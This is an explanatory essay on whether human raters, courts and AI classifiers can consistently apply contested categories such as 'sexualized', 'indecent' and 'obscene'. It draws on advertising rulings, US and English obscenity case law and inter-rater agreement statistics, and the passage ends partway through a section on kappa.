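# Can AI models consistently apply contested categories such as "sexualized" or "indecent"?

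## What "sexualized" and "indecent" mean, and why people apply them differently

Laws, advertising codes, platform rules and AI systems all classify pictures and text by their sexual content, using terms such as "nude", "sexually explicit", "sexualized", "indecent" and "obscene". People who speak the same language often disagree about which of these terms fit the same picture. A company that builds an AI system to filter images or refuse some requests for them still has to decide which terms apply. It usually does this by paying people to judge examples and training the model on their judgments, so the model's decisions depend a good deal on how the company handles disagreement among those people.

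In March 2025 the Guardian's website carried an ad for the clothing brand Diesel that showed the model Katie Price, aged 46, in a bikini, holding a handbag in front of her. Thirteen people complained, some because they thought the ad sexualized women. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in Britain, agreed that it did. The ASA accepted that Price looked confident and in control, but noted that she was standing in a house, not on a beach, and that the bag's handle framed her breasts and drew attention to them. Diesel and the ASA agreed about almost everything visible in the picture, but Diesel called it a celebration of Price's sexuality and empowerment.

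| Word | Meaning | Does it fit the Diesel ad? |
|---|---|---|
| Nude | Without clothes | No |
| Sexually explicit | Showing sexual activity or genitals | No |
| Sexualized | Presented so as to invite sexual interest, with or without nudity | Yes for the ASA, no for Diesel |
| Indecent | Offending accepted standards of propriety; the legal scope differs by country and statute | Depends on whose standards and which statute |
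| Obscene | In US law, sexual material that fails a three-part test and loses free-speech protection | Almost certainly not |

Anyone can check the top two rows by looking. Something can be "sexualized" without nudity or explicitness. The ASA's *Revised Calvin Klein ruling* describes a poster of the singer FKA Twigs as "overtly sexual (though not sexually explicit)". The meaning of "indecent" depends on the rule that uses it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting in the United States, applies it to material that shows or describes sexual or excretory organs or activities in a way that is "patently offensive" by the community standards of the day. American law bans indecent programs from the air at certain hours and obscene ones at all hours, so a regulator's choice between the two words can determine whether a program may be broadcast at all.

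People also disagree about how to apply words that have nothing to do with sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses an English case about a man who towed a poultry shed down a road on iron wheels, when the law required pneumatic tires on any "vehicle". The magistrates thought the shed was not a vehicle, but the appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of that Act, which Parliament had passed partly to protect the roads. Everyone in the case knew what "vehicle" meant, and the answer might have been different under a law taxing vehicles.

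Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, sees a case for keeping value words like "indecent" in legislation, because people have to think about what they are doing to apply them, which may respect their intelligence more than a precise rule would. But he warns that the person who applies the rule to their own conduct and the official who applies it afterwards may reach different answers, as with Diesel and the ASA.

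### Four sources of disagreement

A rater (or annotator) is a person who judges items for a dataset, a study or a moderation team. Raters can differ over "sexualized" because the word has a vague boundary. Images range gradually from swimwear catalogs to pornography, with no obvious point where "sexualized" begins. The ASA once cleared a set of H&M bikini posters whose poses it found at most "mildly sexual". It said the models' tilted heads drew attention to their chests, which might look suggestive in another context, but the posters advertised swimwear and were set on a beach. In 2019 Clearcast, which vets ads before they run, passed a swimwear ad for the retailer Missguided. It accepted that some poses had a sexual tone but did not consider them overly sexualized. The ASA decided that they were. These rulings use "mildly", "overtly", "highly" and "overly" to describe degrees of sexualization,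 but nobody has defined where one degree ends and the next begins.

Raters also bring different moral standards. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge about fifty AI-generated images each, from a set of 1,000. For one image, generated from a request for a secretary sitting on a table, raters gave "sexual" as the reason for harm 19 times and "stereotype" 18 times, while four answers were "not harmful". Across all the images, comments that appealed to purity, a moral concern linked to disgust, were associated with higher harm ratings and slightly lower agreement among raters.

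Missing context is a separate problem, because a picture doesn't show who made it, for whom, or whether the person in it consented. Someone can send a photograph to a partner who later posts it out of spite, and a rater who has only the file can't tell the two uses apart. Diesel said its ad was part of a campaign meant to challenge stereotypes, but the ASA judged the picture alone because some readers would not have seen the rest of the campaign. A rater who knew about the campaign and one who didn't could disagree about the ad without either being careless.

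Other disagreements are mistakes, as when a rater skims, misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button. Only these are errors in the usual sense, because the rater would take the answer back on a second look, without new information. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) defines error as a rater's failure to follow the instructions, and the remedy is feedback, retraining or removal. Where the instructions leave the answer open, or the answer depends on the rater's values, the remedy it lists is to improve the instructions. Retraining raters in these cases teaches them the organization's view but doesn't correct an error.

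The best count of how much disagreement is error covers offensive language, not images. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, took 2,574 tweets that five raters had split over whether to call offensive, and had a trained linguist assign each split a main cause. The linguist attributed 1,699 splits to the raters' own beliefs and sensitivities, 503 to ambiguous language, 360 to missing information and 12 to carelessness. The count for carelessness is probably lower than usual because the makers of the dataset had already screened out poor raters. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause. When a second linguist sorted a sample of 200, the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so identifying why people disagree is also partly a matter of judgment.

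*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports a milder version of the pattern in two collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Error can account for a larger share when the work is tedious. For *MObyGaze*, Tores, Ancarani and colleagues (2025) had pairs of experts go through 20 feature films looking for objectification, which is closely related to sexualization and means presenting a person as an object, often of desire. When the experts reviewed their disagreements over which features were present in a scene, they found that many arose because one of them had overlooked something.

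One way to separate a mistake from an opinion is to ask the same person again. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing how much raters agree with one another to how much they agree with their own earlier answers. Someone who calls the Diesel ad sexualized in March and again in June, against the majority both times, holds a view, while someone who changes their answer either found the question hard or wasn't paying attention. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether the answers to a task better fit a single underlying truth or structured differences between individuals. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes systematic from random variation, on the grounds that a model can learn only the systematic part.

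### Contested, or merely vague?

It is less clear whether further discussion could ever settle the moral disagreements. The philosopher W. B. Gallie, in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), thought it could not for some words. People who dispute whether a picture is a work of art may disagree about what "work of art" means, and each can have respectable arguments, whereas people who dispute whether it is in oils or tempera agree about what those words mean. Gallie called a concept essentially contested when its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes of the first kind. Such a concept credits something with a valued achievement that has several parts. People can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts in ways nobody could predict. Each side also knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

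Strictly, "indecent" fails the first of these conditions, since it expresses disapproval, and Gallie had in mind achievements such as art and democracy. A skeptic might add that the word is merely vague, like "tall". Everybody agrees that height is what matters for "tall", and only the cutoff is unclear. If "indecent" is vague in the same way, people should disagree mainly about cases near the cutoff, and setting a precise cutoff should end most of the disagreement. That seems about right for "revealing", at least when it means only how much skin the clothes leave bare.

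It seems wrong for "sexualized". Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, argues that disputes like Gallie's can arise from any word that combines several dimensions with no settled way to weigh them, even if the word expresses neither praise nor blame. His example is "painful". People can know every fact about a day of long, dull pain and a day with short bursts of sharp pain, and still disagree about which was more painful, because they weigh intensity and duration differently. The ASA and Diesel were in much the same position, with the regulator giving most weight to the handbag and the company to the pose.

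The film data also suggest that a list of features helps, but that somebody still has to weigh them. Tores and colleagues listed 11 features that can contribute to objectification, including clothing, posture, speech and type of shot. Experts could also record that some features were present but not enough to make the scene objectifying. They used that option for 31% of the segments they marked, and were sure of objectification in 24%. The segments they were sure about had 3.1 features on average, while those with insufficient evidence had 1.7.

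People can still make progress on such disputes. Väyrynen notes that they often settle on a weighting for the purpose at hand, as cooks might agree on what counts as spicy. A company that writes a content policy does something similar. It gets a usable answer, but it hasn't shown that people who weigh things differently are wrong.

### From a rating to a verdict

A rating is one person's answer about one item. Training usually requires a label, which is the answer recorded for the item. A common way to get one is to collect several ratings and keep the answer most raters gave. With five raters, a 3–2 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label, so the label doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. Training repeatedly adjusts the model so that its outputs on many labeled items move closer to their labels. The model can then score items that nobody has rated, and the developer picks a cutoff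 above which an item counts as, say, sexualized.

Once an item has a label, other systems act on the label without rechecking the item. The Guardian had a process for stopping harmful ads, but the Diesel ad didn't trigger it because the ad came through an automated marketplace under a category the process permitted.

A safety classifier is a model built only to mark content as allowed or not allowed. It typically gives a score that the developer can inspect, and the developer can move the cutoff. When a chatbot or an image generator refuses a request, there may be no score to inspect. The refusal often comes before any picture exists, and the wording, the stated purpose and the earlier conversation can all change the result. Some products also run a classifier over the request or the finished image, so a user who gets a refusal may not know which part of the system produced it. Developers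 train chatbots partly on human ratings of their replies, which can teach them to refuse, and this training also tends to lose disagreement among raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that major public preference datasets either had one rater per item or kept a single consensus label.

### Four kinds of consistency

Human regulators also struggle to apply these categories consistently. In January 2024, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) banned a Calvin Klein poster of the singer FKA Twigs, ruling that it presented her as a stereotypical sexual object. It cleared two posters of the model Kendall Jenner from the same campaign. On March 6, the ASA republished the ruling, saying that the poster did not objectify FKA Twigs but was still banned because its image was too overtly sexual for a poster that anyone might see (Osborne Clarke, 2024).

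Consistency with one's own earlier answers means giving the same verdict on the same item. The ASA changed its answer on the question of objectification deliberately and with reasons. A chatbot can change its answer for no reason, because such models usually choose their words partly at random.

Consistency across equivalent cases means that irrelevant differences don't change the verdict. The ASA reopened the case because it thought its wording had treated the three posters inconsistently. Critics also asked why nobody had banned Calvin Klein's ads with the actor Jeremy Allen White, and whether race explained the outcome, which the ASA denied. But people may disagree about which cases are equivalent, often for the same reasons they disagree about the verdict.

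Checking whether a decision follows a written rule is easy only when the rule's wording settles the case. The British advertising code forbids ads likely to cause "serious or widespread offence", but two careful readers can disagree about whether a particular poster breaks that rule.

Consistency with people means giving the same answers as human raters, which is only partly possible when the raters disagree. If five raters split 3–2, a single verdict can agree with at most three of them.

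A system can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a filter that bans bikinis could give the same answer every time, treat similar pictures alike and apply its rule exactly, but it would still have blocked the H&M posters that the ASA cleared.

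## How courts define obscenity and indecency, and where judges disagree

In *Roth v. United States* (1957), a case about a New York bookseller who had sent sexual material through the mail, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment, which protects speech, does not protect obscenity. The government can therefore imprison someone for selling an obscene book, but if the book isn't obscene, the seller usually has a constitutional right to sell it. For the next sixteen years, the justices had much the same trouble with "obscene" that raters have with "sexualized". They could usually say whether a particular book or film was obscene, but they couldn't agree on a test.

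Older American cases often followed an English test from 1868, which let a judge condemn a whole book for what a few passages might do to an impressionable reader. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority in *Roth*, asked instead whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the dominant theme of the material as a whole appealed to prurient interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The new test gave serious novels more protection, but it did not settle whether "community" meant a town or the whole country, or how to treat a work that was both arousing and good.

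In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a movie theater manager for showing *The Lovers*, a French film. Six of the nine justices voted to reverse, but no opinion got more than two votes. Justice William Brennan wanted a national standard, while Chief Justice Earl Warren, who dissented, wanted a local one. Justice Potter Stewart thought that states could punish only hard-core pornography. He doubted that he could ever define the term, but wrote "I know it when I see it" and added that this film did not qualify. His line fairly describes how a lot of rating works, although it has become a joke about vague law. Stewart may well have judged consistently, but he had no rule that he could give to anyone else.

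### A majority without a reason

By 1967 the justices held at least five positions on obscenity. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the government had no power to punish it at all. Stewart still limited it to hard-core pornography. Brennan, Warren and Abe Fortas had added a requirement that the work be utterly without redeeming social value, which Byron White did not accept as a separate requirement. John Harlan would have given the states much more freedom than the federal government to restrict obscenity.

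In *Redrup v. New York* (1967), the Court stopped trying to settle on one test for obscenity. Its unsigned opinion listed several of the justices' differing views and reversed the judgments in three cases, two of them criminal convictions, because none of the judgments could stand under any of those views. After that, each justice applied his own test, and if five of them thought the material was not obscene, the Court reversed in a line or two that cited *Redrup*. Justice Brennan later counted 31 cases the Court had handled this way.

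The justices issued a batch of these reversals on June 12, 1967. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cobert v. New York* (1967), five justices voted to reverse, while Warren, Brennan and Tom Clark would have upheld the conviction, as would Harlan for separate reasons. Fortas voted to reverse although he had signed the same test as Warren and Brennan a year earlier, so even justices who shared a definition could disagree about a particular item. Brennan did not object to the reversal in *Avansino v. New York* (1967), and Warren and Clark also did not object in *Friedman v. New York* (1967). Presumably the material differed, but the rulings don't describe it, so a bookseller who read all of them would have learned very little about what was safe to sell. The practice continued under a new chief justice, Warren Burger, who said in *Carlos v. New York* (1969) that the Court should not have taken the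 case.

A majority of a court can agree on a result without a majority agreeing on any one reason for it. Suppose five judges review a conviction for selling a novel to an adult.

| Judge | When the state may punish the sale | This novel | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never, if the buyer is an adult | Irrelevant | Reverse |
| B | Only if the book is hard-core pornography | It is not | Reverse |
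| C | Only if the book has no social value at all | It has a little | Reverse |
| D | If its main appeal is to prurient interest | It is | Affirm |
| E | If its main appeal is to prurient interest | It is | Affirm |

The bookseller wins 3–2, but the tests used by judges A, B and C would each lose 4–1 if the judges voted on them separately. The test with the most support is the one shared by D and E, who were outvoted. If the next novel is no more explicit but has no social value, Judge C changes sides and the conviction stands, 3–2, although no judge has changed their mind about the law. A lawyer could have predicted this only by knowing each judge's own test, and the prediction would become unreliable once one of the five retired.

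The same thing can happen with a majority label. Three raters may call a picture "not sexualized", one because there is no nudity, one because the pose is relaxed and one because it is a swimwear ad. The dataset records their shared label but not their reasons, so a model trained on it has to infer from many other examples which features mattered.

### The Miller test

Five Supreme Court justices agreed on one definition of obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973), after several of the justices who had disagreed in the 1960s had left the Court. Under Burger's majority opinion, material is obscene only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

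| Question | Whose standard applies |
|---|---|
| Would the average person find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest? | The community's |
| Does it show or describe, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines? | The community's for what is offensive, the statute's for which conduct counts |
| Does the work as a whole lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value? | A reasonable person's, wherever they live |

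The Court took another fourteen years to settle the rules in the last column. In 1977 it confirmed that jurors should judge offensiveness by their own community's standards, and in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) it held that the value of a work does not vary from place to place. So a novel can be patently offensive in one county and not in the next, but its literary value is the same in both.

Burger defended local standards because he thought the country was too large and varied for a single one. He saw no reason people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what people tolerated in Las Vegas or New York. He also thought the second question would give sellers fair warning, since a state has to name the kinds of sexual conduct its law covers.

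Jurors who apply the test have to estimate what an average member of the community would think, not report their own reactions, and they might estimate badly. Prosecutors don't have to offer evidence about community standards, although defendants sometimes bring surveys. Juries therefore rely largely on their members' impressions of their neighbors.

Judges can still overrule a jury's finding of obscenity. A Georgia jury convicted a theater manager for showing the Hollywood film *Carnal Knowledge*, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that nudity alone did not make material obscene and that juries did not have "unbridled discretion" to decide what was patently offensive. Under this ruling, even a very strict community cannot treat a film like that one as legally obscene.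 But the justices had to watch the film themselves to decide the case, only a year after *Miller* was meant to relieve them of such work.

### Which community counts online

Unlike someone who mails a magazine to Mississippi, a person who puts a video on a website usually hasn't chosen which communities will see it, and someone who sends bulk email may have no idea where the recipients live. If local standards apply, a prosecutor can bring the case in a strict district, and a publisher who can't block that district has to follow its standards everywhere.

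Two federal appeals courts disagreed within a few months about whether juries should apply a national standard to obscenity on the internet. In *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), an appeal by two men convicted over sexual spam, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that they should, including for email. The Supreme Court had never said so, and the Ninth Circuit relied on a combination of separate opinions from *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), in which several justices had worried about local standards online without agreeing on a solution. It still upheld the convictions, because the law had been too unsettled for the trial judge's mistake to count as a plain error.

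*United States v. Little* (2010) involved a California pornographer charged in Tampa, Florida. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, declined to follow *Kilbride*. It regarded the remarks in the 2002 opinions as nonbinding passing comments, so *Miller*'s local community standards still applied. The decision was unpublished, which limits its force as precedent. The two courts disagreed partly about how to count the opinions in the 2002 case, because the justices had agreed on little beyond the outcome.

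Neither a national nor a local standard seems very satisfactory. A national standard is the same for everyone, but Burger had already dismissed such standards in *Miller* as "hypothetical and unascertainable", and it isn't obvious how a jury in Phoenix would find out what the average American thinks. A local standard is easier for jurors to estimate, but the publisher doesn't know in advance which community's jurors will apply it.

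### Six factors and no weights

American law treats sexual images of real children separately. Since *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the government has been able to ban them whether or not they are obscene, because making them harms a child. The federal test is whether the image shows "sexually explicit conduct", and the law lists five kinds. Four are types of sexual act. The fifth is the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area, and Congress has never defined "lascivious". So the legal meaning of "sexually explicit" is disputed in some cases, even though it is the least disputed category in this field.

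In *United States v. Dost* (1986), a federal trial judge in California drew up six questions to help decide what falls under the fifth kind. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) lists them:

1. whether the focal point is the genital or pubic area
2. whether the setting is sexually suggestive
3. whether the pose is unnatural or the clothing inappropriate
4. whether the child is clothed, partly clothed or nude
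5. whether the image suggests sexual coyness or willingness
6. whether the maker intended or designed it to produce a sexual response in the viewer.

Most federal appeals courts adopted the list in some form. It has six yes-or-no questions but no rule for which combinations of answers are enough. In *United States v. Matthew McCoy*, which the Eighth Circuit decided in 2024, the trial judge had given the jury eight factors, including any captions, and told them, "You decide what weight, if any, to give to each". Two jurors could follow that instruction, agree on all eight factors, and still reach opposite verdicts.

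The factors also differ in kind. The fourth is close to a purely factual question about whether a feature is present. The second and fifth depend on whether something is sexually suggestive, which is most of what the jury was already trying to decide. The sixth concerns the maker's purpose and has caused the most trouble. The Kansas Federal Public Defender's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to take up the issue, describes appeals courts as divided over whether the photographer's private thoughts matter, whether a minimum number of factors must be present, and whether jurors should see the list at all. It quotes the First Circuit's complaint that the factors had "fostered myriad disputes" and drawn courts away from the words of the statute.

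The sharpest disagreement followed *United States v. Hillie*, a case about hidden-camera recordings of a child doing ordinary, nonsexual things. A jury convicted the man who made them. In 2021 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the *Dost* factors and reversed the convictions. It held that an exhibition was lascivious only if it connoted one of the four sexual acts elsewhere on the statutory list. The panel loosened this test the next year but still held that the convictions could not stand. *United States v. Charles Hillie* (2022) requires the display to connote sexual desire, or an inclination toward any type of sexual activity, on the part of the child or of someone or something else in the image.

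Judge Gregory Katsas, who agreed with the result, relied on grammar. The statute forbids making a picture of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, and one form of that conduct is a lascivious exhibition. He argued that "lascivious" therefore has to describe what happens in front of the camera, and that a voyeur's motives can't turn changing clothes into sexual conduct. Several other appeals courts, including the Second, Seventh, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, have read the phrase to mean that the picture itself can be the exhibition, which the photographer makes lascivious by presenting the child for a voyeur's gratification.

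The judges agreed about what the recordings contained, and nobody suggested that they fell just short of a threshold. They disagreed about whether the word describes the conduct, the picture or the maker's purpose, so measuring the recordings more precisely wouldn't have helped. Raters who label pictures "sexualized" can differ in the same way, if one is judging the person's behavior and another is judging the photographer's choices. If their instructions don't mention this difference, it will remain in the data.

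Judge Neomi Rao, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the court should have left the matter to the jury, whose verdict was reasonable. The Department of Justice argued similarly in its 2026 brief, in a case from the Ninth Circuit with comparable facts, that common sense rather than categorical rules should determine whether an exhibition is lascivious. It called the disagreement among the appeals courts narrow and listed five similar petitions that the Supreme Court had turned down in 2024. The Kansas defender, by contrast, argued that a phrase in a criminal statute "should not mean different things in different jurisdictions". In hidden-camera cases, the choice of reading can decide whether the defendant has committed this crime at all, though the government may be right that most cases would come out the same way under either reading. Susan Graber, one of the Ninth Circuit judges who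 upheld the conviction, suggested that Congress might write clearer text.

### "Indecent" in England and on American television

English judges have mostly avoided these arguments by refusing to define "indecent". In 1965 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Parker, described "indecent" and "obscene" as points on one scale of offense against "recognised standards of propriety", with "indecent" at the lower end. In *R v Stamford* (1972), a man charged with sending indecent material through the post wanted to call expert evidence about public attitudes. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had been right to refuse, because jurors were to decide for themselves what the recognized standards were and whether the material offended those standards. English courts use the same approach for indecent photographs of children, although police analysts have usually graded the images before a jury hears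 the case.

English law settles one of the questions that divide American courts. In *R v Graham-Kerr* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that a photographer's motive has no bearing on whether the photograph is indecent. The jury considers the picture itself and the child's age, so the photographer's motives can neither excuse an indecent picture nor make an innocent one indecent. The sixth *Dost* factor, by contrast, leaves room for American juries to consider motive. Both legal systems leave the meaning of the word to the jury's common sense, but they can give the jury different things to consider.

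Under English law, material is "obscene" only if it tends to deprave and corrupt the people likely to encounter it. This test descends from the one Brennan rejected in *Roth*. *R v Perrin* (2002) applied it to a web page that a police officer in London had opened. The defendant argued that publishers couldn't be expected to know the law of every country where a page might appear, and that prosecutors should be able to act only where the main steps toward publication took place. The Court of Appeal disagreed, so English publishers face a version of the problem in *Little* that involves differences between countries rather than counties.

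The most thorough judicial criticism of inconsistent rulings concerns broadcasting. To decide whether a program is patently offensive, the FCC weighs three main factors case by case: how explicit the program is, whether it dwells on or repeats the sexual or excretory material, and whether it seems intended to pander, titillate or shock. For many years the agency rarely acted against an isolated swear word. In a 2004 case about the singer Bono at the Golden Globe Awards, it announced that a single swear word could be enough. It then applied the new approach to remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie at award shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003.

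Fox and other networks challenged the policy, and in 2010 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found it unconstitutionally vague. The judges noted that the FCC had found "bullshit" patently offensive in the police drama *NYPD Blue*, but not "dickhead". The agency had allowed repeated swearing in the war film *Saving Private Ryan* because it considered the words integral to the film's realism, but had objected to similar words from musicians in a documentary about the blues. The court thought broadcasters could not predict such distinctions, and that some were avoiding legitimate programs as a result.

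The FCC's defense, that context matters, has some merit. A soldier under fire and a celebrity at a podium are in different situations, and a rule that ignored this would be worse in some ways. But if realism excuses soldiers, it is hard to see why it doesn't excuse the blues musicians in the documentary, who were talking as they actually talk, and the agency had no principle that explained the difference. Unlike the *Redrup* reversals, its decisions came with reasons, but a broadcaster could not combine those reasons into a rule that predicted the next decision.

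In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for the networks without deciding whether the FCC's policy was too vague. Fox had broadcast its award shows, and ABC had shown a few seconds of nudity in *NYPD Blue* in 2003, before the FCC announced its 2004 change. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the networks therefore lacked fair notice that such brief moments could break the rules. The Court set aside the agency's findings, including fines of about $1.2 million against ABC and its affiliates, but left the FCC free to keep its policy or change it. It is a mistake to cite the case as proof that "indecent" is too vague to enforce, because the Court established only that a regulator can't apply a new interpretation to programs that aired before it.

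### Age checks and AI-generated images

Recent decisions have kept the *Miller* test, which is more than fifty years old, and extended its use. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes commercial websites verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Texas defined this material with a version of the *Miller* questions adjusted for minors, so the definition covers much that adults have a right to see. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the six-justice majority, reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that age checks are an ordinary way to do it. He considered the burden on adults incidental, so the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdens speech that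 is legal for adults based on its content.

The case was about the level of scrutiny rather than the meaning of the test, but website operators now have to apply a similar test themselves. A jury applies *Miller* to a few items that a prosecutor has chosen, while an operator near the one-third line has to assess its whole catalog before anyone complains. The operator must guess what an average person would find prurient for minors, then calculate a percentage from those guesses. This is easy for a site that carries only pornography. A large mixed site requires an enormous number of judgments, and it's hard to see how anyone could make them without software.

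In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that a man could not be prosecuted for possessing, in his own home, obscene AI-generated images of children (*United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026, reproduced by Law.co). Prosecutors alleged that he had made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but conceded that none showed a real child. The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, but he still faces charges of producing and distributing obscene images and of sending some to a minor.

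Judge John Lee's reasoning combined two Supreme Court cases. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home, though not its sale or transport. In 1990 the Court made an exception to *Stanley* for images of real children, to protect the victims. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it held that this rationale did not extend to virtual images made without a child. The government argued that the new images could help abusers groom children, normalize abuse, sustain the market for real images and make real victims harder to identify. Lee answered that the Supreme Court had rejected each argument in 2002, and that improved technology did not allow a lower court to overrule it.

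Lee expressed misgivings in a separate opinion, which one colleague joined. He wrote that courts would benefit from more guidance because generated images had become almost impossible to tell from photographs. He also noted research that had found abuse images in the training data of a major image generator, which might connect "virtual" material to real victims in a way nobody had considered in 2002. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also sees the ruling as a reason for the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

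The old definition of obscenity has become more important for such images. If an image shows a real child, prosecutors don't need the *Miller* test. If it is wholly artificial, the 2002 decision protects it unless it is obscene, which still depends on a jury's view of prurient interest, offensiveness and value. If it is obscene, the law also distinguishes keeping it at home from making or sending it. A single label such as "illegal" would therefore combine at least three questions: whether the image shows a real child, whether it is obscene, and what someone did with it, which can't be determined from the image.

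### Do open standards give fair warning?

The best argument for words like "obscene" and "indecent" is that no one has written a list that works better. A list of forbidden body parts would catch medical textbooks and Renaissance paintings but miss material that is offensive because of how it presents people. A jury applying these words can consider the whole work, and it can apply today's standards under a statute from the 1950s without waiting for new legislation. The majority in *Roth* added that the Constitution does not demand impossible precision, and that a few hard cases are no reason to abandon a standard that works for most. The argument also fits Waldron's point that value words make people think about what they are doing.

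The main complaint is that people can't know what the law prohibits until they have broken it. The most telling criticism comes from Justice Brennan, who wrote *Roth* and spent sixteen years trying to repair it. He gave up on that effort in his dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), a companion case announced the same day as *Miller*. He concluded that no definition he could think of, including the majority's new one, would tell sellers clearly enough what was illegal. Sellers would avoid lawful material to be safe, and courts would have to keep reviewing material item by item. He would have let states protect children and unwilling viewers, but not suppress obscenity among consenting adults.

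*Hamling v. United States* (1974) makes the lack of warning worse. It requires prosecutors to show that a seller knew the content and character of the material, but not that the seller knew it was legally obscene, so an honest mistake about the community's standards is no defense. The law did adapt to changing tastes in *Jacobellis* and *Jenkins*, as its defenders say it should. But the theater managers in those cases, who had shown well-regarded films, won only after criminal convictions and appeals to the Supreme Court.

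How serious this vagueness is depends largely on the penalty for guessing wrong. The ASA can use words like "overly sexualized" without much injustice, because an advertiser who misjudges them has to withdraw a poster. The same vagueness is much harder to defend when the penalty is prison. It also matters who decides and when. An advertiser can ask for advice before a campaign, but a publisher can't ask the jury, which isn't chosen until after the prosecution begins.

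People can learn a vague standard from explained decisions even when they can't learn it from the definition, as lawyers do with words like "reasonable" and "negligent". The *Redrup* reversals failed as examples because they came without reasons, and the FCC's decisions failed because their reasons were inconsistent. Jury verdicts are less useful than either, since juries normally give no explanation and a second jury has no duty to follow the first. Leaving "indecent" to a jury therefore gives each defendant a judgment that takes account of the context, but it does little to help the next person work out where the line is.

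## How agreement is measured, and how far police analysts agree

In England, police analysts grade indecent photographs of children before a jury sees them. The analysts work under the same open standard as the jurors, so they are partly predicting what a jury would say. If two analysts would grade the same file differently, the evidence against a suspect depends partly on which analyst graded it.

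Researchers in Britain and the Netherlands have measured how far police analysts agree. The kappa scores range from 0.39 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of this variation comes from differences in the images the researchers used and the questions they asked. The scores are also easy to misread without knowing how kappa works.

### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. It is high whenever almost every item deserves the same answer. For example, if ten of 1,000 vacation photos contain nudity, a rater who answers "no" every time without looking will still agree with a careful rater on 99% of the photos.

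Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept their own overall share of "yes" and "no" answers but gave them at random. The bottom of the fraction is the largest possible improvement over chance, and kappa is the share of that improvement the raters achieved. With the vacation photos, chance agreement is already 99%, and the careless rater does no better than that, so kappa is zero.

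Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017), in *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, had five people go through files from a closed British police case and mark each image as an indecent image of a child or not. One pair of raters both rated 1,774 images and agreed on 92% of them. But they agreed on only 42% of the images that at least one of them had marked as indecent.

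Those two percentages are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened. The raters disagreed on 8% of the images. If both flagged a share *b*, then *b* ÷ (*b* + 8) has to equal 0.42, which makes *b* about 5.8%. That leaves 86.2% that neither flagged. Assuming that the disagreements split evenly, the full table is:

| | Rater 2 flagged it | Rater 2 did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flagged it | 5.8% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
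| Rater 1 did not | 4.0% | 86.2% | 90.2% |
| Total | 9.8% | 90.2% | 100% |

By chance, both raters would flag the same image about 1% of the time (0.098 × 0.098) and both would pass it about 81.4% of the time (0.902 × 0.902), so chance agreement is about 82.3%. Kappa is therefore (92 − 82.3) ÷ (100 − 82.3), or 0.55, which matches the published figure. If one rater had made all the extra flags, kappa would be 0.56, so assuming an even split makes little difference.

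Both raters flagged about 103 images, and only one rater flagged each of another 142. A second rater who flagged nothing would have agreed with the first on about 90% of the images, only two percentage points less than the actual second rater did.

Krippendorff's alpha instead subtracts from 1 the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For this pair that is 1 − (8 ÷ 17.7), again about 0.55. Alpha works for any number of raters, even if each has judged only some of the items, and it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. The software in the British study showed the files to each rater in a different order, so the raters had not all judged the same images. Kloess and colleagues therefore calculated a separate kappa for each of the ten possible pairs, whereas alpha could have given one figure for all five people.

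### Is kappa too harsh?

Some statisticians think kappa is unfairly low when one answer is much more common than the other. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes the "paradox" that kappa can then be low even though raters agree on nearly everything. If raters agree on 92% of images, kappa is 0.84 when each flags half the images, but 0.55 when each flags a tenth.

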